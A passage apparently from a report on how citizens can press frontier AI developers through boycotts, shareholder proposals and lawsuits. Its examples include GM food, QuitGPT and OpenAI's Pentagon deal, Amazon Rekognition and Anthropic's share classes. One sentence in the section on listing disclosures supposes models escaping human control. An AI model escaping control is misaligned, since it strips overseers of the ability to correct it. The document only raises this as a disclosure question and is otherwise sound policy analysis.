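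These rates are probably too high for boycotts in general, because King's sample included only boycotts that newspapers mentioned. The Stanford Social Innovation Review (2003) argues that a full count would probably show that most boycotts fail. Coverage tends to be heaviest when the grievance is serious, and a serious grievance might have forced a concession anyway, so the link between coverage and success is not all due to the press.

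Share prices give a more direct measure of how coverage affects a company. *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (King, 2011) compared each target's share price over two days with what its past performance and the wider market would predict. Prices fell by about half a per cent when a boycott began and by a further 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage, according to Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). An earlier study of 342 protests, summarised by BYU, found that a company's shares lost a tenth of a per cent for every paragraph of coverage in The New York Times, and that the number of protesters made no difference.

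A company can also respond to bad publicity without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, followed 221 boycotts and found that the targets published more claims about their good works, such as charity and environmental protection, especially when press coverage was heavy. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?* (2017), King suggested that companies might do better to wait instead until attention moved on, because activists were announcing so many boycotts.

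### Genetically modified food in British shops

Consumers had their greatest success against a technology when British supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-label food in 1998 and 1999. There was no single organised boycott, but shoppers complained, campaigners protested, and the supermarkets acted to avoid losing customers.

The frozen-food chain Iceland acted first, promising in March 1998 that all its own-label food would be free of GM ingredients from May. Many in the industry had said this was impossible because American exporters mixed GM and conventional soya. But Iceland's chief executive, Malcolm Walker, had found suppliers, mainly in the United States, who would keep the two separate, according to FWi's *Iceland pledge GM-free food* (1998). This made it hard for the other chains to claim that they had no choice.

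The big supermarket chains mostly held out for another year. Then, in early 1999, newspapers took up the campaign against "Frankenstein foods", and the chains gave in within months. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced that spring that they would withdraw GM ingredients. Tesco, the largest chain, followed in late April, along with the food manufacturer Unilever. The Independent reported that these two announcements came hours after a cabinet minister had defended GM food. By July, Sainsbury's had reviewed its products with more than 1,000 suppliers and said it had eliminated GM ingredients from its own brand, according to FWi's *Sainsburys eliminates GM food* (1999).

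Supermarkets acted against GM food when only a minority of their customers objected to it. Tesco did so after a survey in which one in four wanted GM products off the shelves, according to FWi's *Food giants join GM ban* (1999). Marks & Spencer told a House of Lords inquiry that its customers had demanded the change, but when the peers asked how many, the answer was a rather small percentage. Even fewer had asked for GM food, as The Conversation notes. A supermarket could therefore lose customers by keeping GM soya but would lose almost none by dropping it.

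Dropping GM ingredients was fairly cheap for the supermarkets. Just over 150 of Tesco's 20,000 own-label products contained modified soya or maize, and non-GM supplies were available. Because the chains' own names were on the packets, suspicion of one ingredient could spread to the whole shop. Public trust in official assurances about food was already low after the government's handling of BSE ("mad cow disease").

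The grocery market was also concentrated. Tesco, Sainsbury's and Asda had about 60 per cent of sales in late 2000, so a campaign that persuaded a few head offices could change what most of the country ate. In *Fighting "frankenfoods"*, Schurman (2004) argues that this kind of industry structure was a primary reason for the movement's success in Western Europe. In *Targeting capital*, Schurman and Munro (2009) compare Britain with the United States, where a similar movement had a negligible effect on the market. Campaigners there did better with the federal organic standard than with ordinary groceries.

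The supermarkets' demands then moved up the supply chain. *What Can the Adoption of GM Foods Teach us* (Mohorčich, 2018) explains that buyers at each stage could press their suppliers, from shops to manufacturers to traders and finally to farmers. In February 2000 the supermarket Iceland said that its animal products would soon come only from livestock reared on non-GM feed, a warning aimed at American farmers choosing their spring crops. American soya exports to Europe had already fallen by 31 per cent between 1995 and 1999, according to figures cited by the campaign site GMWatch in *Tesco and Asda act to phase out meat and dairy products*. Prices and competition from other exporters may explain part of that fall.

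In June 1999 several EU governments said they would block new approvals of GM crops, and the EU approved none until 2004. The supermarkets were only part of the cause, since ministers faced the same hostile public. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46 to 65 per cent in France and from 51 to 81 per cent in Greece. But once the largest retailers had stopped selling GM products, governments had less commercial reason to approve more of them.

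British consumers had closed a market to GM technology, with lasting effect, but they had not stopped its spread. Walker wrote 21 years later that British food had remained almost entirely GM-free, and he claimed the credit for Iceland. According to the same account, in GMWatch's *GM food was "foisted on consumers"*, Iceland and most other chains now allow GM animal feed because keeping it separate became too expensive. Farmers elsewhere kept planting GM crops, and the area they cover worldwide grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 40 million in 1999 and 185 million in 2016.

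### The exodus from WhatsApp

Users of online services have found it harder to sustain pressure. In January 2021 the messaging service WhatsApp told users to accept a new privacy policy by 8 February or lose access. Many feared that its owner, Facebook, would read their messages, although these remained encrypted and the changes mainly concerned messages to businesses. Telegram, a rival, reported 25 million new users in three days.

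WhatsApp postponed the deadline to May and later dropped its threat to restrict people who had not accepted. But it kept the policy, and by 2025 it had more than 3 billion monthly users, up from about 2 billion before the protest. People could install Telegram without leaving WhatsApp, and few could leave while their family and colleagues still used it. Regulators could do more, and in 2024 India's competition authority fined WhatsApp's owner, Meta, about $25 million over the policy.

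### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

Leaving a chatbot is easier than leaving a social network, because users don't need their friends to move with them. In late February 2026, many users of OpenAI's ChatGPT said they were leaving it in protest at a military contract.

The dispute began over Anthropic's $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. According to Fortune (2026), the company wanted explicit bans on using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that could strike without human oversight. The department reportedly gave it a deadline to loosen its restrictions. When the talks broke down, President Trump said that federal agencies would stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement to deploy OpenAI's models on the department's classified network (Euronews, 2026). Altman had publicly supported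 Anthropic's position earlier that week.

A campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT. It demanded a public, legally binding commitment that OpenAI would take no part in mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Open Magazine's *'QuitGPT'*. Street protests were small, but the campaign claimed 1.5 million online participants by 2 March and more than 2.5 million later that week.

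Both figures count more than lost customers. The 1.5 million included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website, according to Roya News' *Campaign Urges Boycott of ChatGPT After Controversial Deal*. FOX 13's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that the 2.5 million combined cancellations, pledges and social media posts. Some news outlets still reported that 2.5 million users had left. In June the campaign gave a narrower figure, 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026). Even 2.5 million would have been less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users.

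App data show that some people did leave. The research firm Sensor Tower recorded a sharp rise in ChatGPT uninstalls and one-star reviews from the day of the deal. It estimated that American uninstalls on 28 February were up 295 per cent on the day before, and Anthropic's Claude rose to the top of Apple's American chart of free apps. But even a one-day increase that large may represent a small share of all users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription or stop anyone from using ChatGPT in a browser.

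### Why OpenAI amended the contract

By 3 March OpenAI and the department had agreed to new terms that barred the department from "intentionally" using OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data bought from commercial sources. Altman also said that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use the service without "a follow-on modification" to the contract, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

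The amendment gave the protesters part of what they wanted. It added language on surveillance, but the word "intentionally" leaves room for incidental surveillance, and a later modification could include the intelligence agencies. The reported additions did not include the ban on autonomous weapons that QuitGPT had demanded.

Lost revenue probably doesn't explain the change, because OpenAI renegotiated within days, before it could have known how many subscribers would stay away. In a memo reported by Fortune (2026), Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This fits King's finding that companies concede to protect their reputation.

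The boycott was only one of several threats to that reputation. The public had learned from Anthropic's refusal which protections a developer could insist on, and Altman had endorsed those protections days before signing a contract that seemed weaker. Journalists and lawyers who examined the published terms pointed out that agencies can legally buy Americans' personal data, a gap that the amendment then addressed. Their criticism therefore probably affected the wording more than the cancellations did.

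OpenAI also faced pressure from its staff. Before the deal, dozens of them had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over the contract a few days after the amendment.

Public criticism overall very probably caused the amendment, since OpenAI had announced the original deal as a success only days earlier. The boycott made that criticism more visible and gave reporters a number to put in headlines. But OpenAI would probably have made a similar change without the boycott, because it would still have faced pressure from its staff, the press and the comparison with Anthropic. The Defense Department also agreed quickly, which suggests that it gave up little under the new terms.

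This boycott was unusual because the government was on the other side. *Blacklisted Businesses* (McDonnell and Werner, 2016) found that boycotted companies received fewer government contracts, presumably because officials did not want to be associated with them. Here, the boycotters objected to a government contract, and the administration had just punished the company they preferred.

### What the boycott could have cost

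OpenAI has not published figures on how many people cancelled or came back. ChatGPT kept growing despite the cancellations. In June 2026 Sensor Tower reported that it had reached a billion monthly app users faster than any app before it, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT becomes the fastest app to reach 1 billion monthly active users* (2026). That total doesn't show whether the protesters returned, because new users could have replaced those who left for good. Caswell (2026) reported in *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* that QuitGPT was still active that month.

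As an illustration, suppose that all 2.5 million people left and that 5 per cent of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would have lost 125,000 subscriptions, worth $2.5 million a month. If all of them had been paying, it would have lost $50 million a month. The 5 per cent figure is close to the share of all ChatGPT users who paid at the time (about 50 million out of 900 million), but people who join a campaign to cancel subscriptions may be more likely than average to have one.

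At the end of March 2026, OpenAI said that its revenue was about $2 billion a month. The smaller loss would have been roughly 0.1 per cent of that, and the larger one, $50 million a month, 2.5 per cent. Businesses supplied more than 40 per cent of revenue, or at least $800 million a month, which is 16 times the larger loss. OpenAI had also just raised $122 billion from investors, about 2,400 times the larger monthly loss. Its revenue has presumably grown since then, which would make both losses a smaller share of it.

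The comparison with investors' money is a little unfair to the boycotters, because investors pay for expected growth, and a small loss of customers can change their expectations. King's studies measured this effect in the share prices of listed companies. OpenAI was private in March 2026, so it had no daily share price for the headlines to affect. Caswell reported in June that the company was considering a stock market listing, which would give bad publicity a more direct effect and allow shareholders to vote on proposals.

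### Which AI decisions a boycott can affect

Boycotters have the best chance of changing decisions that the public can see and that a company can easily reverse. For a frontier developer, these include decisions about customer contracts, privacy settings and product features. OpenAI could amend a few clauses in days without giving up the contract. A decision to train a larger model is much harder to influence because outsiders may not know about it, the company has usually committed the money already, and much of that money comes from investors and business customers.

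The history of GM food suggests that consumers can sometimes also influence investment. In the late 1990s, some of the world's largest biotechnology companies reduced their agricultural investment, concentrated on a few crops or sold their farming divisions, according to the publisher's description of Schurman and Munro's *Fighting for the Future of Food*. *From Streets to Suites* (Weber, Rao and Thomas, 2009) found that protest weakened the supporters of biotechnology inside German drug companies, and that some of these companies moved investment away from domestic projects. In both cases opponents targeted a whole technology, so a company could not escape the opposition by pointing to a worse competitor.

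Some QuitGPT supporters encouraged people to switch to Claude, and the new subscriptions helped pay for Anthropic's frontier models. This may still have been useful, since a developer that turns down a government contract is in a stronger position if it gains customers by doing so. Switching rewards the more cautious developer but does not slow the development of frontier AI.

A boycott of all frontier AI would avoid this problem, but it would be much harder to organise. British shoppers gave up nothing they valued when supermarkets dropped GM soya, whereas many people find chatbots useful. AI is also part of search engines, email, banking, maps and phones, as KESQ's *Is it actually possible to boycott AI in 2026?* (2026) points out, so a person who cancels every chatbot subscription will still be using it. The businesses that build AI into these services are in much the same position as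 the supermarkets were, because they sell the product under their own names. But a supermarket could replace GM soya with ordinary soya at little cost, while a company that gave up AI would often have to pay people to do the work or offer its customers a worse service.

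## Shareholder proposals

Shareholders can ask a company's other owners to vote on what it does. Since 1942, a federal rule has required listed American companies to include such proposals on their own ballots. In September 2026, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which wrote the rule, proposed abolishing it.

### How a small investor reaches the ballot

Few shareholders attend a company's annual meeting. Most vote in advance by proxy, which means that they authorise someone else to cast their votes, using a form and an explanatory document that the company sends them. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, the company must include a shareholder's proposal in those materials if the shareholder has held enough stock for long enough:

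- $2,000 of shares for three years
- $15,000 for two years
- $25,000 for one year

Investors may not pool their holdings to reach a threshold. Each may submit only one proposal per meeting, and it may not exceed 500 words. The proposal is usually due about four months before the company sends out its meeting materials.

The company can leave a proposal out on any of thirteen grounds. It may argue, for example, that the proposal would break the law, pursues a personal grievance or asks for something the company has largely done already. The most contested ground is "ordinary business", which keeps shareholders from voting on day-to-day management unless the proposal raises a significant policy issue. A company can also refuse a repeat of a recent proposal that won less than 5 per cent of the vote the first time, 15 per cent the second or 25 per cent after that.

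A proposal that wins a majority still doesn't bind the company. In Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, the law puts the board in charge of managing the business, so shareholders nearly always phrase proposals as requests. Directors do take some risk by ignoring a majority. *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders* (Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben, 2010) found that outside directors who carried out a request that had won a majority were about a fifth less likely to lose their seats.

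### Who casts the votes

Individuals with modest holdings use the rule. According to Mishra's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, a report from the voting adviser ISS, one such investor, John Chevedden, has filed proposals for decades and helped submit proposals for an independent board chair to 71 companies in the first half of 2026. But filing takes persistence and some legal skill, and a small group of regular filers, along with religious orders, pension funds and campaign organisations, file most proposals.

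Fund managers decide the outcome of most shareholder proposals. Many more people own shares through a pension or an index fund than own them directly, and the fund's manager normally votes on their behalf. People who do own shares directly cast votes for only about a third of them. *The Specter of the Giant Three* (Bebchuk and Hirst, 2019) estimated that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street cast about a quarter of the votes at companies in the S&P 500 index. Vanguard's funds supported none of the roughly 400 environmental and social proposals they considered in the 2024 season. Some managers now let their investors choose a general voting policy, but not how to vote on a particular proposal.

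Many funds buy voting recommendations from ISS or Glass Lewis. In 2026, social proposals averaged 34 per cent of the vote when ISS supported them and 10 per cent when it opposed them, according to the law firm Cooley's *2026 Proxy Season Highlights*. The gap overstates ISS's influence, since ISS presumably recommends many proposals that funds would have supported anyway.

An ordinary citizen can file a proposal, but the vote is decided by professionals who have a duty to the clients whose savings they manage. Some advocates see this as an opportunity, because a fund invested across the whole economy would lose money if one company's AI did great damage elsewhere. The fund therefore has a financial reason to vote for caution, even if caution costs that company money. The argument is sound within limits, but the large funds' voting gives little sign that they accept it.

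### Do proposals change what companies do?

The most reliable studies compare proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed, because companies just above and just below 50 per cent should otherwise be similar. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe used this method on governance proposals and found that passing one raised the share price by 1.3 per cent, and adopting one added about 2.8 per cent to the company's value, as summarised in *Lobby Day* (McRitchie, 2026), a shareholder activist's case for keeping the rule. These figures show that some proposals matter to investors, but they are little help in assessing proposals on AI, which rarely come near 50 per cent and concern harm to other people more than the share price.

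Proposals on social issues may work even when they are voted down. *Shareholder Activism on Sustainability Issues* (Grewal, Serafeim and Yoon, 2016) examined 2,665 of them and found that companies' ratings on the issue each proposal raised later improved, although hardly any proposal won a majority. *Investor Activism, Managerial Responsiveness, and Corporate Social Performance* (David, Bloom and Hillman, 2007) had found the opposite in data from the 1990s. Managers tended to settle with powerful shareholders, but the social performance of companies that faced proposals later worsened. David, Bloom and Hillman suspected that managers spent money on resisting the activists instead of solving the problem.

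Both studies rely on outside ratings, which may rise when a company publishes a policy, even if its conduct stays the same. Shareholders also choose their targets, and a company may attract proposals because it is already changing or because it is getting worse. The research therefore supports no more than a modest effect, mostly on what companies disclose.

Vote counts also exclude proposals that were withdrawn because the company offered something in return. Microsoft made such a deal in 2021 with As You Sow, a non-profit that files proposals on environmental issues and wanted customers to be able to repair their own devices. Microsoft agreed to commission an independent study and act on it by the end of 2022, and it later made more parts and repair guides available. The company changed its decision, although federal regulators and state legislators were also pressing manufacturers for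 the same thing.

Most private requests to companies fail, even when a large investor makes them. *Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) examines one large asset manager's records of 2,152 attempts to change the conduct of 613 American companies between 1999 and 2009. The manager succeeded in 18 per cent of them, after a year and a half on average. A small shareholder can threaten an embarrassing vote but otherwise has less to bargain with.

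By the end of June 2026, shareholders had withdrawn 54 of the 275 environmental and social proposals filed that year (20 per cent), compared with 132 of 482 (27 per cent) a year earlier. Mishra suggests that companies have become less willing to negotiate because they expect the proposals to do badly in a vote.

### Amazon's facial recognition

In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that Amazon was selling its facial recognition software, Rekognition, to police forces. The ACLU then ran photographs of members of Congress through the software, which wrongly matched 28 of them to police mugshots. In January 2019 the researchers Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported that Rekognition got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 31 per cent of the time.

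That month a group of shareholders, including an order of Catholic nuns, announced that they wanted a vote. Amazon asked the SEC's staff for permission to leave the matter off its ballot, and the staff refused. In May 2019 shareholders voted on two proposals. One, which received 2.4 per cent of the vote, asked Amazon to stop selling the software to governments unless the board concluded, after an independent evaluation, that it did not contribute to rights violations. The other asked only for an independent study of the risks and received 27.5 per cent, probably about a third of the votes not cast by Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos.

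Amazon kept selling Rekognition to the police for another year. Its shareholders rejected further surveillance proposals on 27 May 2020, two days after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd. Protests against police racism spread across the country. On 8 June IBM said it would stop offering general-purpose facial recognition, on 10 June Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition for a year, and on 11 June Microsoft said it would not sell such software to the police until there was a federal law. Amazon extended its pause indefinitely in 2021.

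Three companies acting within four days of each other probably had a common cause, and the protests are a much more likely cause than a vote that Amazon's management had won easily a year before. Amazon would probably have announced the pause without the shareholder proposals, but they may still have helped. They made Amazon's board defend the product in writing and gave reporters a reason to return to the ACLU's and the researchers' findings, so the criticism was already familiar when the protests made it urgent.

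### Votes on AI

Shareholders have voted similarly on AI, giving some support to requests for information and almost none to requests that would restrict what the board can do.

| Meeting | Request | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
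| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on the sources of AI training data | 36% |
| Amazon, 2026 | Report on whether data centres and AI threaten its emissions targets | 18.4% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Report on the risks of improper use of data in AI | 12.3% |
| Meta, 2026 | Same request as at Alphabet | 10.2% |
| Alphabet, 2026 | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% |

Average support for AI proposals at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, even as the number of proposals reached double figures for the first time. The 2026 figures come from Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026). Mishra counts 18 AI proposals filed across the whole American market, of which 13 went to a vote and received average support of 7.8 per cent.

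Glass Lewis thinks investors are discerning and will overrule a board only if a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible remedy. But self-interest would also explain these votes. Shareholders in these companies are counting on AI to grow rapidly, so they have little reason to vote for anything that might slow it, while a report costs them almost nothing. The requests have also been mild, mainly concerning data, emissions, misinformation, jobs and board oversight rather than how powerful a model the company should train or when it should release it.

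AI proposals did badly in a year that was bad for shareholder activists generally. No environmental or social proposal won a majority in the first half of 2026, whereas five did in the same period of 2025. Shareholders filed 275 such proposals, down from 605 two years earlier. Conservative groups now file many proposals against diversity programmes and climate commitments, and these lowered average support because they received only about 1.6 per cent. Without them, average support rose slightly, from 14.3 to 15.2 per cent.

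### How a majority of outside shareholders can lose

Alphabet and Meta have two classes of voting shares. The public buys shares with one vote each, while the founders hold shares with ten.

Suppose a company has 90 ordinary shares with one vote each and 10 founders' shares with ten votes each, for a total of 190 votes. If the holders of 80 per cent of the ordinary shares support a proposal and the founders oppose it, the proposal gets 72 votes, or 38 per cent, and fails. It would fail even if every outside shareholder supported it, because their 90 votes are only 47 per cent of the total.

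Alphabet's founders held 52.9 per cent of the votes at the 2026 meeting, and Meta's founder held 60.8 per cent, although they owned less than a fifth of their respective companies by value. Shareholders at both companies proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal received 31.2 per cent of the vote at Alphabet and 26.5 per cent at Meta. If the founders voted all their shares against it and everyone else voted, about 66 per cent of the outside vote at Alphabet (31.2 out of 47.1) and 68 per cent at Meta (26.5 out of 39.2) was in favour. Some outside shareholders don't vote, so support among those who did was probably higher.

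The same calculation raises support for the AI proposals, but not to a majority. The request for a report on training data won about 26 per cent of the outside vote at both companies. Most other shareholders therefore sided with the founders, and the proposal would have failed even with equal voting rights.

Unequal voting rights make it harder to resubmit a proposal. Shareholders at Alphabet and Meta voted on the training-data request in 2025 and 2026, and each time it fell short of the 15 per cent that a proposal needs after a second vote. The companies can now leave it out of their proxy statements. To reach 15 per cent of all votes, its sponsors would have needed about 32 per cent of outside shareholders' votes at Alphabet and 38 per cent at Meta. After a third vote, they would have needed 25 per cent of all votes, which would have required a majority of outside shareholders' votes at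 both companies.

### The SEC's withdrawal

For decades, a company that wanted to exclude a shareholder proposal asked the SEC's staff whether they agreed that it could. Their answer was informal, but both sides usually accepted it, so small investors could get disputes settled for free. In November 2025 the staff stopped answering most of these requests, and in August 2026 they stopped altogether, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026).

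By mid-June 2026, companies had included 66 per cent of known proposals, up from 59 per cent a year before, according to Reuters figures in IR Impact's *SEC steps back as proxy referee as regulator ends involvement* (2026). Patterson, Harrison and Kalb suggest in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Trends* that many companies preferred to let a proposal lose a vote than to fight over it. Amazon, however, tried to exclude twelve proposals in 2025 and seven in 2026. Four of the twelve still reached the ballot, but none of the seven did.

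A shareholder who disagrees with an exclusion now has to sue. Shareholders had brought fewer than 30 such lawsuits in fifty years, but they brought five in one month of early 2026, according to Jones Day's *Shareholder Proposal Litigation Increases Following the SEC's Revised Rule 14a-8 Process*. They have done fairly well, as one federal court ordered a company to print a proposal and several other companies settled. But the plaintiff in the AT&T settlement was New York City's pension fund, and someone with $2,000 of shares is unlikely to hire a lawyer over an excluded proposal.

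On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed repealing the rule. According to the summary in its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), the SEC argues that Congress never gave it the power to require companies to carry shareholders' proposals, and that the federal rule has held back the development of state law. After repeal, state law and each company's own documents would determine whether the company must carry a proposal. No state currently requires companies to publish shareholders' proposals, according to the Pulitzer Center's *U.S. Regulator Proposes Another Blow to Corporate Transparency*. Since 2025, Texas has let some listed companies refuse proposals from anyone who owns less than $1 million of shares or 3 per cent of the votes.

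A second change would let management cast shareholders' votes on proposals it has left off the form, unless the shareholders tick a box to prevent it. An investor could still raise a matter at the meeting, where state law allows, but the board would control the votes of all shareholders who had not ticked the box.

The SEC estimates that repealing the rule would save companies about $39.6 million a year, or $49,000 per proposal. McRitchie objects that the SEC put no dollar value on the rule's benefits. This omission is serious because the savings are so small for companies of this size, although his evidence of benefits comes largely from governance proposals and would not justify proposals on AI. The public could comment until 20 November, and the SEC could adopt the change before the 2027 meetings. Opponents are asking Congress to intervene, and they could challenge a final rule in court.

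### Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX

Until 2026, people could buy a shareholder vote on frontier AI only in large companies for which AI was one business among several. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November, after selling shares at $83 each. The sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*). Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the offering for individual investors (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*).

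These investors got shares in the profits but almost no power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company must file before it sells shares to the public, sets out five classes of stock:

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | A single share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters |
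| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Anthropic tells buyers of Class A shares that they will generally be unable to affect any vote, "regardless of how they vote" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). There are two exceptions. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use their controlling share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The share also disappears once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

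The trust is supposed to protect the public. Anthropic created it to help balance profit against the company's stated mission of developing AI responsibly, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They might therefore be more receptive to safety concerns than ordinary investors, but the public does not choose them, and they have no duty to respond to it. Mowshowitz (2026) also concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that its members look better suited to running a company well than to judging the dangers of AI.

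Shareholders have to wait before they can file a proposal, even one that only asks a question. Someone who bought 25 shares at the offering price in November 2026, enough to meet the $2,000 threshold, would have to hold them until November 2029 before filing, so the first meeting to consider the proposal would be in 2030. Anthropic will have trained several generations of models by then, and the rule may no longer exist. An investor who bought $25,000 of shares at the same time could file in late 2027.

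OpenAI is not yet publicly traded. The company submitted a draft registration statement in June 2026 but had not decided when to list, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). Ortutay reported in November that the company did not plan to list before 2027. The draft is confidential, so outsiders cannot yet read what it contains about voting rights or risk. Under the October 2025 restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business. Unless OpenAI changes that arrangement before it lists, its public shareholders will not choose the board.

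### What a listing adds besides votes

A listed company has to publish audited accounts, quarterly reports and a description of the main risks to its business, and it must correct or update some of this information when circumstances change. These requirements are new to the frontier developers. In its registration statement, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and Mowshowitz also finds in the document a business plan that depends on using AI to speed up the development of better AI. He complains that Anthropic plays down the danger and treats slowing down as something the whole industry would have to do together. Citizens who dispute that strategy can now at least quote it from a document for which the company is legally responsible.

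Shareholders can sue if such a document misleads them. After the data firm Cambridge Analytica misused the personal information of millions of Facebook users, investors accused Facebook of describing misuse of data as something that might happen when it knew that it already had. A federal appeals court let these claims go ahead in 2023, and the Supreme Court left that decision in place in 2024. An AI developer could expect a similar suit if it described its models escaping human control as only a possibility after one had already done so.

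Securities law, however, is meant to protect investors from deception, not the public from AI. A company can take a serious risk as long as it describes the risk honestly, and a long list of warnings is a good defence. If a suit succeeds, the money goes to investors who lost money on the shares. Companies may also be able to block these suits. Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily* reports that SpaceX's terms send shareholder disputes to a Texas business court or to arbitration and forbid investors to sue as a class, and that lawyers expect a challenge.

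Anthropic's shareholders can also sue over how its directors balance competing interests. Because it is a public benefit corporation, its directors must weigh investors' returns against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue to enforce that duty only if together they own at least 2 per cent of the company or, once it is listed, $2 million of its shares if that is less. At the offering price, 2 per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $30 billion. Since it listed, a thousand people with $2,000 of shares each have been able to sue together. They would struggle to win, because the law protects directors who made an informed decision without a personal interest in it.

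## Lawsuits over government approval and use of a technology

People who own no shares can also go to court over a technology if a public body has approved it or uses it. They ask a judge to decide whether that body followed the law, which is called judicial review. The judge's order binds the government, so this channel is in principle much stronger than a petition or a boycott. But the judge rules only on whether the decision was lawful, and officials can often make the same decision again by following the correct procedure.

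### Standing, duty and remedy

People who sue must have standing, the right to bring the case. American federal courts require a concrete injury that the decision caused and that a court order could relieve. Disliking a technology is not enough, but a group can sue on behalf of an affected member. The injury requirement has blocked suits over secret surveillance. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that lawyers and journalists who feared the government would intercept their calls lacked standing because they could not show that interception was imminent. British courts require only a "sufficient interest" in the matter.

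Claimants must then identify a legal duty that the public body neglected. American campaigners have most often used the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in January 1970. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. An agency can begin with a short environmental assessment, but must write a full environmental impact statement if it expects significant effects. The act does not require an agency to choose the least harmful option.

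If the claimants win, the judge usually sends the decision back for the agency to redo. The judge may also cancel the approval in the meantime, or issue an injunction forbidding the project to go ahead. An agency that skipped a study can carry it out and then grant the same approval, so most victories only delay a project. But a delay can end the project if the money runs out or the politics change before the agency finishes.

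### Nuclear licensing

Opponents of a nuclear plant at Calvert Cliffs, on Chesapeake Bay, won the first major ruling on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in July 1971. They challenged the rules that the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the nuclear regulator, used to apply the act to all reactors. The AEC's staff wrote an environmental statement for each plant, but the licensing board did not have to consider it unless somebody objected. If the AEC had announced a plant's hearing before 4 March 1971, nobody could raise environmental issues other than radiation there.

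In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit told the AEC to rewrite its rules. Judge J. Skelly Wright wrote that the agency's interpretation of the National Environmental Policy Act "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC could not rely on objectors to raise environmental issues, because it was unrealistic to assume that one would always appear with "the information, energy and money" to challenge the staff. Anthony Roisman, the lawyer for the groups that sued, later said that they had been lucky in their judges.

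The ruling disrupted the whole industry, affecting 60 licensing cases that covered 83 reactors, according to *Environmental Law and Litigation*, a chapter in the NRC's history of nuclear regulation. The AEC decided not to appeal and published new rules within six weeks. Its head of regulation hoped to hold the delays to six months, while others expected licensing to stop for up to a year. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*, an American Nuclear Society article, estimates that the ruling added two years to the time it took to build a plant. The NRC's history attributes part of the disruption to the AEC, arguing that the agency would have suffered less if it had complied with NEPA from the start.

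The claimants won a lasting change in how the government licensed reactors, but they did not stop the plant they were fighting. The AEC let construction at Calvert Cliffs continue during the new review, the first reactor there began producing power in 1975, and the plant is still running. American utilities also kept ordering reactors, and they ordered more in 1973 than in any other year.

Nuclear opponents then persuaded the same appeals court to go further. In 1976 the court sent back an operating licence for the Vermont Yankee plant, partly because it thought the AEC's procedure for assessing nuclear waste was inadequate. It also sent back a permit for two reactors at Midland, Michigan, because the AEC had not considered energy conservation as an alternative to building them.

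The Supreme Court reversed both decisions without dissent in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (1978). It held that courts can rarely make an agency follow more procedures than Congress requires, and that NEPA's demands on agencies are "essentially procedural". Congress had chosen "to at least try nuclear energy", and opponents would have to persuade Congress or the states. In 1983 the Court also narrowed what agencies must study. Residents near Three Mile Island wanted the regulator to consider the psychological harm of restarting the plant's undamaged reactor, but the Court held that NEPA covers only effects closely connected to the physical environment.

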